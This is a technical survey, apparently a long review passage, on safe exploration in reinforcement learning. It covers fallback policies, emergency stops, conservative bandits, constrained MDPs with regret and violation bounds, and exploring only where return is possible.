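On a landing with ten doors, for example, the fallback might wait or enter one of three rooms, each with probability 1/4. If the rooms give rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 per visit and waiting gives none, the fallback averages 0.4 per choice. The learner can try all four options, settle on the room with the 0.9 reward, and never open the other seven doors.

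Kosoy's algorithm confirms the inference for problems with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. If every hypothesis contains the same known policy, its safety check gives the same answer for all of them. The algorithm plans only actions that this policy takes with probability above ε, so every planned action passes. After the learner discards the hypothesis it was following, it can still find an action that passes, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1.

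The algorithm therefore never delegates, and Kosoy's bound on regret against the best overall policy still applies. Even wrongly discarding the true hypothesis can no longer lead the learner into a trap, because the learner chooses from the same actions under every hypothesis. The theorem still requires that the list of environments include the true one and that the fallback be sane in all of them.

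In the one-way door example, the learner gets its information about the door from the fallback policy. If a sane fallback goes through the door with probability 0.1, the learner can infer that the door is safe. If the probability is zero, the learner can infer that it is in the bad world, because a sane policy must sometimes go through in the good world. The learner can therefore read the policy instead of making the 44 queries, but whoever wrote the policy must already have known enough about the door to make the policy sane.

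A sane fallback must do much more than avoid catastrophe. A fallback that bricks up the door and cleans the corridor forever never ends up in the cellar, but in the good world it permanently gives up half of the attainable reward, so it is not sane. A fallback that always takes the same action in a given state can be sane only if it is already optimal, which standing still rarely is. If it is optimal, the learner has nothing to improve.

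The probabilities of dangerous actions must also be exactly zero. A policy that sends a robot into the cellar once in a billion steps is safe enough for most purposes, but a learner allowed to take any action the policy might take could send the robot there at the first opportunity. The fallback in Wendl and colleagues' theory draws its actions from a bell curve cut off at the limits of what the system can do. It might therefore take any available action, so restricting the learner to the fallback's possible actions rules out nothing. Their assumptions limit the expected cost of the fallback as a whole, but not the harm that each of its possible actions could do if the learner repeated it.

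A readable random fallback is still useful if all it does is avoid catastrophe with certainty. If its choices depend only on the current state, the fallback might have taken any finite path that the learner takes by choosing from the menu, so no such path can lead to a catastrophe. But the best policy on the menu may be far worse than the best policy overall, and some items on the menu may lead irreversibly to lower rewards.

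### When doing nothing is safe

Doing nothing is an obvious candidate for a fallback policy, because it needs little design and most machines can do it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) examines inaction in a related role, as the default policy for an impact regularizer. The regularizer penalises an agent for changing its surroundings, compared with what would have happened under the default policy. That default should be safe, and many researchers have used inaction.

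Lindner and colleagues consider doing nothing a reasonable fallback for a cleaning robot, but potentially disastrous in tasks that need continuous control. An agent that does nothing while driving a car on a motorway will probably crash. Doing nothing can be unsafe even from the start of the run, since the agent may take over from a human when the car is already moving.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes what happens when a method treats doing nothing as a harmless default. On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash from any point, so an agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the spill is no worse than the crash. Following the road would be a better default, but the paper notes that this is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues write that experts can sometimes design a safe policy by hand,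 though this takes time and is not always feasible. They regard safe defaults for continuous control as an open problem.

Inaction is therefore a fallback only where the situation stays safe if nobody intervenes, which depends on the state as well as the machine. A cleaning robot can safely stand still in a corridor but not on a railway crossing. A learner that relies on inaction has to recognise states where stopping is dangerous before it reaches them, and stay out of them.

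A fallback can also brake instead of doing nothing. Wendl and colleagues compared their own algorithm with an earlier one called SAILR, which uses a braking fallback, in a simulated navigation task. They reduced the radius of the goal from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. Both algorithms started learning from a policy trained on the larger goal. The new algorithm also used this policy as its fallback, whereas SAILR used a hand-written rule that braked the robot. SAILR respected the cost limit but learned more slowly. Wendl and colleagues conclude that a fallback should also guide exploration, which makes sense because a stationary robot gets no nearer to the goal. But the two algorithms differ in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of braking.

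### The emergency stop

Wachi and colleagues assume a much more powerful kind of stop, an emergency action that is certain to take the agent from any state straight back to the start. The agent may use it only when it cannot find an ordinary action that is sufficiently certain to be safe.

At every step, the agent estimates the cost of each action and the largest error the estimate might contain. It may take an action only if the estimate plus this error stays within the current limit. With a limit of 0.3, an estimated cost of 0.2 passes if the possible error is 0.05 but fails if it is 0.15. If no action passes in the state it has just reached, the agent stops and starts a new episode.

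The agent also receives a penalty for the action that brought it to the state where it stopped. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest possible error among the actions available in that state. If the constant is 1, a stop made with a possible error of 0.5 reduces the reward by 2, and one made with a possible error of 0.01 reduces it by 100. The penalty is therefore larger when the agent stops with good evidence than when it stops mainly out of ignorance. As the agent learns more, it recalculates the penalties for its earlier stops.

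If the error estimates are correct with probability 1 − δ, the agent stays within the limit throughout training with at least that probability. Finding the best policy requires further conditions. Wachi and colleagues assume that the best policy always stays at least ζ below the limit. Once the possible error is at most ζ/2 everywhere, all of this policy's actions pass the check. For example, with a limit of 0.3 and a margin of 0.1, the true cost of these actions is at most 0.2. If the possible error is 0.05, the estimated cost is at most 0.25, and adding the possible error gives at most 0.3. If the penalty is also large enough, the best policy in the problem with the stop is the same as in the original problem.

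In two simulated navigation tasks, with five runs each, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit in every episode. Three standard algorithms repeatedly exceeded the limit, and a fourth, designed for strict constraints, exceeded it in some episodes. But after training, the agent with the emergency stop earned less reward than the others. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the error estimates were sometimes too cautious, so the agent stopped too often and explored too little.

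Wendl and colleagues object that the assumption is restrictive, since such an action can effectively "stop time" in any state. The action combines a reset with a fallback that works everywhere and takes effect at once, so no state can trap an agent that has it. The robot in the cellar could press the button and return to the corridor, and it would lose only one episode by going through the one-way door. The agent still has to avoid harmful individual steps, but the assumption rules out irreversible ones.

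Wachi and colleagues argue that the emergency stop is natural in safety-critical applications, where it is usually better to guarantee safety even if a human has to intervene. The agent then still depends on people to some extent, which a fallback is supposed to avoid, but the rescuer only has to bring the agent back and doesn't need to know what it should have done. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that rescue can be expensive in hazardous places, and suggest that the agent would then have to learn to return to the start by itself.

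An emergency stop is easy to provide in a simulator. The nearest equivalent for a car on a motorway is braking, which takes time and distance and can cause a collision, so the learner has to start braking while there is still room.

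## Exploring within a known safety margin

A learner whose fallback policy performs better than the safety limit requires can use the difference to explore. How fast it learns depends on the size of this margin. This relationship is easiest to calculate in a bandit problem, where one choice does not affect the next.

### Saving up for an experiment

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) describes a fictional company that earns money from clicks on its website. Its engineers have a page design that works, but the manager suspects that other designs would earn more. The company cannot afford to let revenue fall more than 10 percent below its current level at any time. A standard bandit algorithm might break this limit early on, because it experiments most when it has little data.

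In each round of the formal version, the learner chooses between the fallback (the current design) and m untried actions. The fallback earns μ₀ per round on average, and every action has an average reward between 0 and 1. After every round t, the learner's total expected reward must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is the share of the fallback's earnings that the company is willing to lose. The safety margin is therefore αμ₀ per round.

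Suppose the fallback earns 0.5 per round and an untried action may earn nothing. If α is 0.1, each round with the fallback adds 0.05 to the safety margin, and a trial that earns nothing subtracts 0.45. The learner can make its first trial after 9 rounds, because it has then earned 4.5, the minimum total required after 10 rounds. If α is 0.01, it has to wait 99 rounds. In the first case, a trial that earns 0.45 or more doesn't reduce the margin, so a learner that finds good alternatives early can soon experiment freely.

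The simplest algorithm runs the fallback until its margin above the required total reward would cover the worst losses that a standard algorithm could cause in the rest of the run, then switches to that algorithm for good. Wu and colleagues show that this is wasteful and propose alternating between the two instead. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard method that adds an allowance for uncertainty to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest sum. Before taking that action, Conservative UCB calculates the lowest total reward consistent with its data. If ten trials of an action averaged 0.6 and the error could be as large as 0.3, it counts each of those trials as 0.3. If the total would still satisfy the limit after one more trial, the algorithm takes the action. Otherwise it uses the fallback for that round. As the possible error shrinks, the same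 ten trials count for more, so better evidence also leaves more room to explore.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB stays within the limit in every round, and its regret against the best action after T rounds is at most on the order of

√(mTL) + mL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with T. The first term is the regret that the standard method would have without any limit. The second is the price of the limit. With ten untried actions, a million rounds, a fallback reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first term is about 3,200 and the second 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm that saves first has a bound of about 63,000, because the limit multiplies its regret by 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding to it.

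No algorithm can avoid the second term altogether. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that respects the limit must, for some set of rewards, have an expected regret of at least m/(51.5αμ₀) or √(mT)/7.2, whichever is larger. With ten untried actions, 100,000 rounds and a fallback reward of 0.5, √(mT)/7.2 is about 139. If α is 0.01, m/(51.5αμ₀) is only 39, so the limit doesn't raise the lower bound. If α is 0.001, it is 388, which becomes the lower bound. The result holds even if the learner has to satisfy the limit only at the end of the run.

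These are worst cases. If the fallback is almost as good as the best action, the learner loses little by using it often. In a simulation with a fallback reward of 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Conservative UCB with α = 0.1 eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted method. It did only slightly worse when it also had to learn the fallback's reward.

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to problems such as choosing advertisements for individual customers, where the options change from round to round. They describe each option by a list of numerical features and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all options, so trying one advertisement gives evidence about the others. Their algorithm takes a promising option only if the limit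 would hold under the worst weights that fit the data. It needs the fallback in only a finite number of rounds, however long the run, so the total reward lost to the limit is a constant. In simulations with 100 options and the tenth best as the fallback, the algorithm never broke the limit, while the unrestricted version broke it in many of the first 1,000 rounds when α was small.

Both guarantees concern expected reward, so a run of bad luck can still push the company's actual revenue below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* solves this problem with a 2020 formulation that applies the limit to the reward the learner has actually received.

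### A limit on the cost of an episode

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action also changes what the learner can do next, so the learner has to judge whole policies. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies a constrained MDP with K episodes of H steps each. Each step has a reward and a separate cost, both with means between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit τ. The learner starts with a fallback policy whose expected total cost per episode, c⁰, is below τ, which leaves a safety margin of τ − c⁰. The learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs.

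Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, treats rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically. It chooses a policy for each episode as follows:

1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode. From these records it calculates the average reward, the average cost and the frequency of each next state.
2. It calculates an error allowance √(Z/N) for each combination, where N is the count and Z is a logarithmic factor that rises as the designers demand more confidence.
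3. It adds a multiple of this allowance to each estimated reward, which makes unfamiliar actions attractive.
4. It adds 1 + H|S| times the allowance to each estimated cost, where |S| is the number of states. The large factor is there because an error about the next state can distort the estimates for all later steps.
5. It calculates what the fallback would cost in this pessimistic model. If the result is at least halfway between c⁰ and τ, it runs the fallback for the episode.
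6. Otherwise it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. It finds this policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

Step 5 checks whether the learner's model is precise enough to certify the fallback, which the learner already knows is safe. If the model is too vague for that, the learner may be unable to certify any policy. Once the learner can certify the fallback by a margin, it can also certify policies that differ only slightly, such as one that rarely takes an untried action in one state. These deviations produce data that reduce the error allowance, and the learner can then certify larger deviations.

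The first phase can be extremely long. Suppose a problem has ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a billion episodes, and the fallback always follows the same path. The limit is 1, the fallback's cost is 0.5, and the designers accept a one percent chance that the guarantee fails. The first phase lasts until the fallback's pessimistic cost drops below 0.75. This takes about 600 million episodes because the allowance added at each of the ten steps is multiplied by 101. If the fallback's cost is 0.75 instead, the phase takes about four times as many episodes. The formulas serve to prove a theorem, and a practical version would need much tighter estimates.

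### How the margin enters the regret

The theorem for OptPess-LP says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy respects the limit and the total regret against the best policy within the limit is at most on the order of

H³√(|S|³|A|K)/(τ − c⁰) + H⁵|S|³|A|/(τ − c⁰)²,

up to logarithmic factors and for margins below 1. |A| is the number of actions. The first term is sublinear in the number of episodes. The second does not grow with K apart from logarithms. It includes the cost of the first phase, in which the learner runs only the fallback and may lose up to H per episode.

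Halving the margin doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Because the bound on average loss per episode falls as 1/√K, a learner with half the margin needs four times as many episodes to reach the same bound.

An example shows where the factor 1/(τ − c⁰) comes from. Suppose the best policy has a cost of exactly 1, which is also the limit, and the learner's uncertainty adds 0.01 to its estimate. The learner cannot certify this policy as safe, but it can certify a mixture of it with the fallback. The mixture must contain about 2 percent of the fallback if the fallback's cost is 0.5, but almost 4 percent if it is 0.75, because each use of the fallback then lowers the cost by only half as much. To keep the learner moving toward the best policy, the algorithm adds a larger bonus to uncertain rewards when the margin is small. This bonus makes the regret bound depend on the margin.

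Earlier algorithms for the same problem had no such factor in their regret, but their total excess cost grew like √K. Over a million episodes, that is about 1,000 units of excess cost, again ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues reduce it to zero, and the margin in the denominator is part of the tradeoff.

### When a safe policy exists but nobody knows which

Without a fallback, the learner cannot certify any policy as safe in the first episode, so it cannot guarantee zero violation, though it may still be able to limit the total violation. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, assumes that some policy has a cost of only c⁰, but does not need to be given that policy.

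The algorithm multiplies estimated cost by a penalty weight and chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward after subtracting the result. The weight rises after an episode whose estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls after one whose estimated cost is below it. The algorithm also aims for a stricter limit than the real one, and the gap between them shrinks roughly like 1/√k by episode k. The stricter limit makes the weight rise faster early on, and later keeps cost far enough below the real limit to offset the early excess. The bound on regret is about the same as for OptPess-LP, and the total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of episodes.

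However, this total is a net figure. If the limit is 1, an episode that costs 10 exceeds it by 9, and 18 later episodes that cost 0.5 each cancel the excess. This may be reasonable for a budget, but *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is not for accidents, because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. A learner that alternates between costs of 0 and 2 has zero net violation, even though it breaks the limit in half of all episodes. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) also distinguishes "soft" violation, which allows cancelling, from "hard" violation, which adds up only the excesses.

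Stradi and colleagues bound the hard kind. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, first searches for a safe policy using two standard learning procedures, one that looks for policies that reduce violation and another that directs it to whichever constraint is currently least well satisfied. The search ends when the policies tried so far have, on average, stayed below the limits by clearly more than the possible error. CV-OPS then uses a random choice among those policies as its fallback. Unless the estimates are wrong, which is unlikely, all violations occur during the search. The length of the search does not depend on the total number of episodes, but the bound on it grows like 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin that any policy attains, so halving ρ makes the bound 16 times as large.

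*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same plan to learners with several goals. The learner estimates a safe policy first, and all violations are confined to that phase. In both cases the learner must go through a dangerous period to get a safe policy, which a fallback would have given it at the start.

### Mixing in the fallback by chance

OptPess-LP assumes that each action's average reward in a given state stays the same. Stradi and colleagues drop this assumption and let an adversary choose new rewards before every episode, which covers cases where customers' tastes or a robot's tasks change. The costs still come from a fixed distribution. Stradi and colleagues measure regret against the single policy that would have earned the most reward over the whole run while staying within the limit.

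When a fallback is available, their algorithm S-OPS makes a random choice at the start of each episode. It runs the fallback with some probability and otherwise runs a candidate policy that it wants to explore. If w is the pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost and w exceeds the limit τ, the probability of running the fallback is

(w − τ)/(w − c⁰).

With this probability, the expected cost of the episode is τ if the candidate is as bad as estimated, and lower otherwise. When there are several constraints, S-OPS calculates the probability for each and uses the highest.

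The next table uses the formula to give the probability that S-OPS runs the candidate when episodes have a maximum cost of 10 and the limit is 1.

| Pessimistic cost of the candidate | Fallback costs 0.5 | Fallback costs 0.75 | Fallback costs 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (nothing known) | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 83% | 71% | 33% |
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S-OPS therefore begins to explore in the first episode, with no data, while OptPess-LP first has to learn enough about the fallback. In both cases, a small margin mainly slows the start. In the top row, the candidate's share shrinks almost in proportion to the margin, so a learner with a margin of 0.05 takes about nine times as long to gather its first data as one with a margin of 0.5.

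Stradi and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a fallback with a safety margin, because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A cleaning robot in a corridor has such a policy, but Lindner and colleagues observed that a car on a motorway does not. The learner also needs to know the fallback's constraint cost, or at least an upper bound on it.

### How much of the price is unavoidable

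Later work improved other parts of the bound before addressing its dependence on the margin. Bura and colleagues' DOPE (2022), short for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration, improved the dependence on the number of states, and Yu and colleagues' DOPE+ (2025) improved the dependence on episode length. The leading term in both bounds is still divided by the fallback's margin, according to Zuo and Stradi (2026) in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*.

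Zuo and Stradi distinguish the margin d of the fallback that the learner is given from ρ, the largest margin that any policy attains. Most earlier bounds do not make this distinction. A delivery robot might have a cautious but clumsy fallback that stays only 0.05 below the limit, while another policy, unknown to the robot, stays 0.5 below it. With S-OPS, the small margin would hurt the robot's performance throughout the run.

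Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the poor fallback to look for a better one. In each round, it finds the policy that would have the largest margin if all uncertainties turned out well, then calculates a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin. While this estimate is too low, the algorithm mixes the policy with the fallback by the same rule as S-OPS, so the search stays within the limit. The search ends when a policy's pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ. That policy becomes the new fallback, and S-OPS takes over.

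The regret of MA-OPS grows like √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), ignoring factors for the size of the problem. For the delivery robot and a million episodes, √K/d is 20,000, while the new expression comes to 2,000 + 40. The poor fallback now adds only the 40, and this regret does not grow with the number of episodes.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can have a better dependence on K, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. To prove the first term, they consider a low-loss action whose cost is exactly at the limit in one possible world and about 1/√K above it in another. The learner cannot tell these worlds apart within K episodes. To be safe in the second, it must use a worse action with probability about 1/(ρ√K) in every episode, which adds a loss of about √K/ρ over K episodes.

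The argument for the second term uses two worlds that differ in which of two promising actions is safe. A policy that respects the limit in both worlds can use these actions only with a probability of about d/ρ. Each use provides information proportional to ρ², so an episode provides about dρ on average. The learner therefore needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to identify its world, and must rely on the fallback until then. This resembles the one-way door, except that the margin allows the learner to gain a little information.

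The margin disappears from the bounds if the learner may sometimes exceed the limit. Stradi and colleagues' third algorithm, SV-OPS, needs no fallback or margin, only that some policy meets the limit. Both its regret and its hard violation grow like √K. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) obtains the same growth rates for fixed cost distributions with an algorithm that can also handle costs chosen by an adversary. But Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K must have a regret of at least about √K/ρ in some problem, so its regret bound must depend on the margin ρ.

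The table shows how the main bounds grow when margins are below 1, again without logarithms or the size of the problem.

| Algorithm | What the learner has at the start | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, DOPE+ | A fallback with margin d | √K/d + 1/d² | None |
| S-OPS, with Zuo and Stradi's improved analysis | A fallback with margin d | √K/d | None |
| MA-OPS | A fallback with margin d | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | None |
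| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some safe policy with margin d | √K/d + 1/d² | Constant, after cancelling |
| CV-OPS | A guarantee that a policy with some margin exists | √K/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ | Constant, without cancelling |
| SV-OPS | A guarantee that some policy meets the limit | √K | √K, without cancelling |

### What zero violation permits

"None" in the last column means only that the expected cost of each episode stays within the limit, and that expectation averages over the learner's own random choices. In the example with a limit of 1 and a fallback cost of 0.5, S-OPS runs an untested policy in the first episode with a probability of 5.3 percent. If that policy is selected, the learner follows it to the end of the episode, although it may cost 10, which is the maximum and ten times the limit. The episode still counts as free of violation, because 94.7 percent of 0.5 plus 5.3 percent of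 10 is 1.

In 1,000 episodes, the limit would permit about 53 episodes of maximal cost. S-OPS would normally have fewer, because it observes the costs and stops treating a harmful policy as promising. But even a learner that knew everything about the environment could keep using a policy that is occasionally very harmful. Suppose the most rewarding policy within the limit costs 10 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others. Its expected cost is 1, so the learner would choose it every time.

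This is acceptable for costs that add up and that the operator can make up for, such as energy, delays, wear or lost revenue. For a delivery company, ten units of delay on one day and none on the next nine may be about as bad as one unit on each of the ten days. The resets also fit such cases, because the vans are back at the depot each morning and can still drive despite yesterday's delay.

Some guarantees also don't cover all of the learning process. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) proves a bound on constraint violation for problems with very many states. With ten steps per episode, its algorithm runs 21 episodes in each round of learning, but the bound excludes the auxiliary episodes it uses to collect data. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), "strict feasibility" means that the policy returned at the end of learning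 respects the limit. Neither guarantee covers damage that a robot causes while collecting this data.

### A single fatal event

A natural reply is to set the limit, τ, close to zero. Suppose a catastrophe ends the episode and is the only event with a cost, which is 1. The expected cost of an episode is then the probability of a catastrophe, and τ is the highest probability that the designers permit. Even with a limit of 0.01, a learner that takes the full permitted risk in every episode has almost no chance of surviving 1,000 episodes. For a 99 percent chance of surviving all of them, the limit has to be about 0.00001.

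The safety margin τ − c⁰ can never be larger than the limit τ, because the fallback's expected cost c⁰ cannot be negative. Even with a perfectly safe fallback, the factor 1/(τ − c⁰) in the regret bound of OptPess-LP is then at least 100,000. This makes the bound useless for a run of 1,000 episodes, because it exceeds the largest possible regret, which is H per episode. A longer run does not help, because the designers have to lower τ in proportion to 1/K to keep the total risk at 1 percent. The leading term of the bound then grows like K^(3/2), while the largest possible regret grows only like K.

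The one-way door shows that better proofs cannot remove this obstacle. If the robot's total risk of ending up in the cellar must not exceed 1 percent, it can go through the door in at most 1 percent of runs in either world. In at least 99 percent of runs in the good world, it therefore never discovers the hall, and its regret grows linearly. Wu and colleagues similarly observe that if α shrinks in proportion to 1/T in a bandit problem, the learner can explore only a constant amount, and the problem becomes trivially hard.

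The confidence level δ, which is the probability that inaccurate estimates cause the guarantee to fail, enters the bounds only through a logarithm. In the example with a billion episodes, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the error allowances by about 12 percent. Making it very unlikely that the learner exceeds its permitted risk therefore has little effect on the bounds, but reducing the permitted risk itself worsens them considerably.

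Another reply is to set limits on warning signs instead of on the catastrophe itself. A limit on how often a car comes within a metre of an obstacle leaves a usable margin, because the learner can recover from near misses and learn from them. This works if the designers know which signs precede a catastrophe and the learner cannot get from normal driving to a crash without passing through them. A learner gets no such warning before an irreversible step it has never seen.

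Designers can also apply the limit to each decision, so that the learner cannot offset a low reward in one round with higher rewards in others. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the action chosen in every round to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the fallback's. With a fallback reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, each action must have an expected reward of at least 0.45. Even after ninety-nine rounds with the fallback, the learner cannot try an action whose expected reward might be zero. In an MDP, the corresponding rule would limit the danger in every state the learner enters.

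Such a rule comes much closer to what people mean by safety, but it changes how the learner can use the margin. The learner can no longer take an action merely because it will do so rarely. It has to show beforehand that the action is good enough, which requires some similarity to actions it already knows. If rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance between actions, a learner that starts at a reward of 0.5 and must stay above 0.45 can move at most 0.05 away from the fallback's action in its first step. Halving the margin halves that distance. As Zuo and Stradi note, bounds for limits on individual actions are better when the best action itself has a known margin, and it may have none even if the fallback has a large one.

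## Exploring only where return is possible

Limiting the danger of each step keeps the learner in states similar to those it already knows. In a Markov decision process this is not enough, because a harmless state can have no safe way out. For example, a skier can safely take an easy slope into a valley without a lift and then be unable to get back up.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. The learner may follow an exploration policy only if some return policy would bring it home with at least a chosen probability when someone recalls it at a random time. The learner must judge a single return policy against all the versions of the environment that it considers possible. Suppose the way back from a junction is on the left in one version and on the right in another, the two are equally likely, and a wrong turn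 is final. A way back exists in both versions, but any return policy fails half the time, so going to the junction is unsafe.

Deciding whether a policy with the required return probability exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that is quick to check. They plan with average transition probabilities and subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. The learner may reject some safe policies, but every policy it accepts meets the original condition.

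They tested this on a map of a two-kilometre by one-kilometre area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Without the return condition, it soon got stuck in a crater, where it could learn almost nothing more. When it had to be able to return with a probability of 98 percent, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as it did without the condition. At 70 percent, the reduction was about eleven times as large as without the condition.

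### One step of expansion

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), the learner knows from the start where every action leads, but not which states are safe. Each state has a safety score that must not fall below a threshold h. The learner can measure this score, with some noise, in the states it visits. It starts in a set of states that its designers know to be safe and that it can travel between without leaving the set. The set can be a single state if the learner can stay there. The learner's fallback policy is to remain in this set.

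The learner enlarges the set by repeating five steps:

1. It calculates an interval for the score of each state that contains the true score with high probability. The lower end is l(s) and the upper end u(s).
2. It infers which other states are safe. The score changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is a known smoothness constant (also called a Lipschitz constant). A state s therefore passes if l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ in the current set, where d is the distance between the two.
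3. It adds a state that has passed only if it can reach that state in one step from the current set and get back to the set through states that have also passed.
4. It looks for states in the enlarged set where a favourable measurement could certify something new, and ignores the rest.
5. It goes to the state with the widest interval among these, by the shortest safe path, and measures the score there.

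Suppose a robot moves along a row of four cells. It can stay where it is or move to a neighboring cell, but a ledge between cells 3 and 4 lets it drop to cell 4 and not climb back. Each cell has a score, which must be at least 0.5 for the cell to be safe and differs by at most 0.2 between neighboring cells. All four cells have a score of 0.8, but the robot knows only that cell 1 is safe. Its fallback is to stay there.

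A single measurement in cell 1 may be off by 0.2, so the score could be as low as 0.6 there and 0.4 in cell 2, which is too low for cell 2 to pass. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so after 16 measurements it is 0.05. The score is then at least 0.75 in cell 1 and 0.55 in cell 2, so cell 2 passes. Cell 3 is two steps away and could still be as low as 0.35. The robot can get back from cell 2, so it moves there, takes another 16 measurements and certifies cell 3 in the same way.

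| Cell | Reward per step | Lowest possible score, judged from the cell before | Way back | Can the robot enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Known to be safe | – | Yes, from the start |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.55 | No | Never |

Cell 4 passes the safety test as easily as the others. The robot stays out of it only because it could not return.

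### What the theorem guarantees

The reachable safe set contains every state that repeated expansion could certify as safe if the learner knew the scores in its current set to within a small error ε. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their learner never enters an unsafe state and certifies this whole set after a finite number of measurements. The bound on the number of measurements is higher when the set is larger or the score can change rapidly between neighbouring states, and halving ε more than quadruples it.

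Here δ covers the entire run, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost per episode. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider such a limit insufficient when a single violation can do damage. The robot in the row can still explore freely because it can measure how close it is to danger while it is still safe. Without such measurements, a learner that must keep its total risk of a fatal error near zero could hardly explore within a safety margin. For example, if a floor showed no sign of weakness until it collapsed, the robot would have nothing to extrapolate from.

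The theorem also requires known, deterministic moves, a correct smoothness constant, and a bound on the score's irregularity. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the expansion step to random moves by requiring that the learner can arrive and return safely despite the randomness. Murali and colleagues drop the bound on irregularity but still need the smoothness constant. They also replace the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an unvisited state from similar ones and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while updating their estimate, a weighted average of nearby measurements, takes the same time however many there are. Their learner first explores and then maximises reward inside the certified set. In their tests, it found nearly three times as many safe states as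 a method based on Gaussian processes, without a safety violation.

Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm on another map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. They also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe next move. When it checked only for a way back and not for steep slopes, it treated every place as one it could drive out of and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Without step 4, it stayed safe but explored only a small area, because it took measurements where they could not certify anything new.

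### Machines with unknown dynamics

A real machine moves through a continuum of states, and its designers rarely know exactly how it will respond. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function to certify that a policy will return the system to a goal state. The function gives each state a number, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like height in a bowl. If every step under the policy lowers this number throughout the region where it is at most c, a system that starts in that region stays there and eventually settles at the goal.

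The fallback policy only has to work in a small region around the goal. The learner may try an untested action if the highest value that the next state could have, given the data, is at most c, because the fallback can then bring it back. With c = 1, the learner may act if this value is 0.9 but not if it is 1.1. As the data improve its model, the learner changes the policy to enlarge the region, and the new policy becomes the fallback for the next round. Most methods with a safety margin instead keep the fallback fixed.

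Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm finds the largest region that the given Lyapunov function can certify, up to a chosen accuracy. In a simulation, a practical version without this guarantee learned to balance a pendulum whose motor was too weak to catch it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the safe region was considerably larger, and the pendulum had never fallen. Wendl and colleagues object that the theory relies on resetting the system by hand at every time step.

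*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) needs no such resets, but it assumes that the learner knows how the machine moves and only has to locate the obstacles. The learner plans a trip from a safe region to a place where a measurement would be informative and back. It then has to explore only the edge of what it can certify. After each measurement, it may plan a new trip from where it is, as long as it still has a safe way back.

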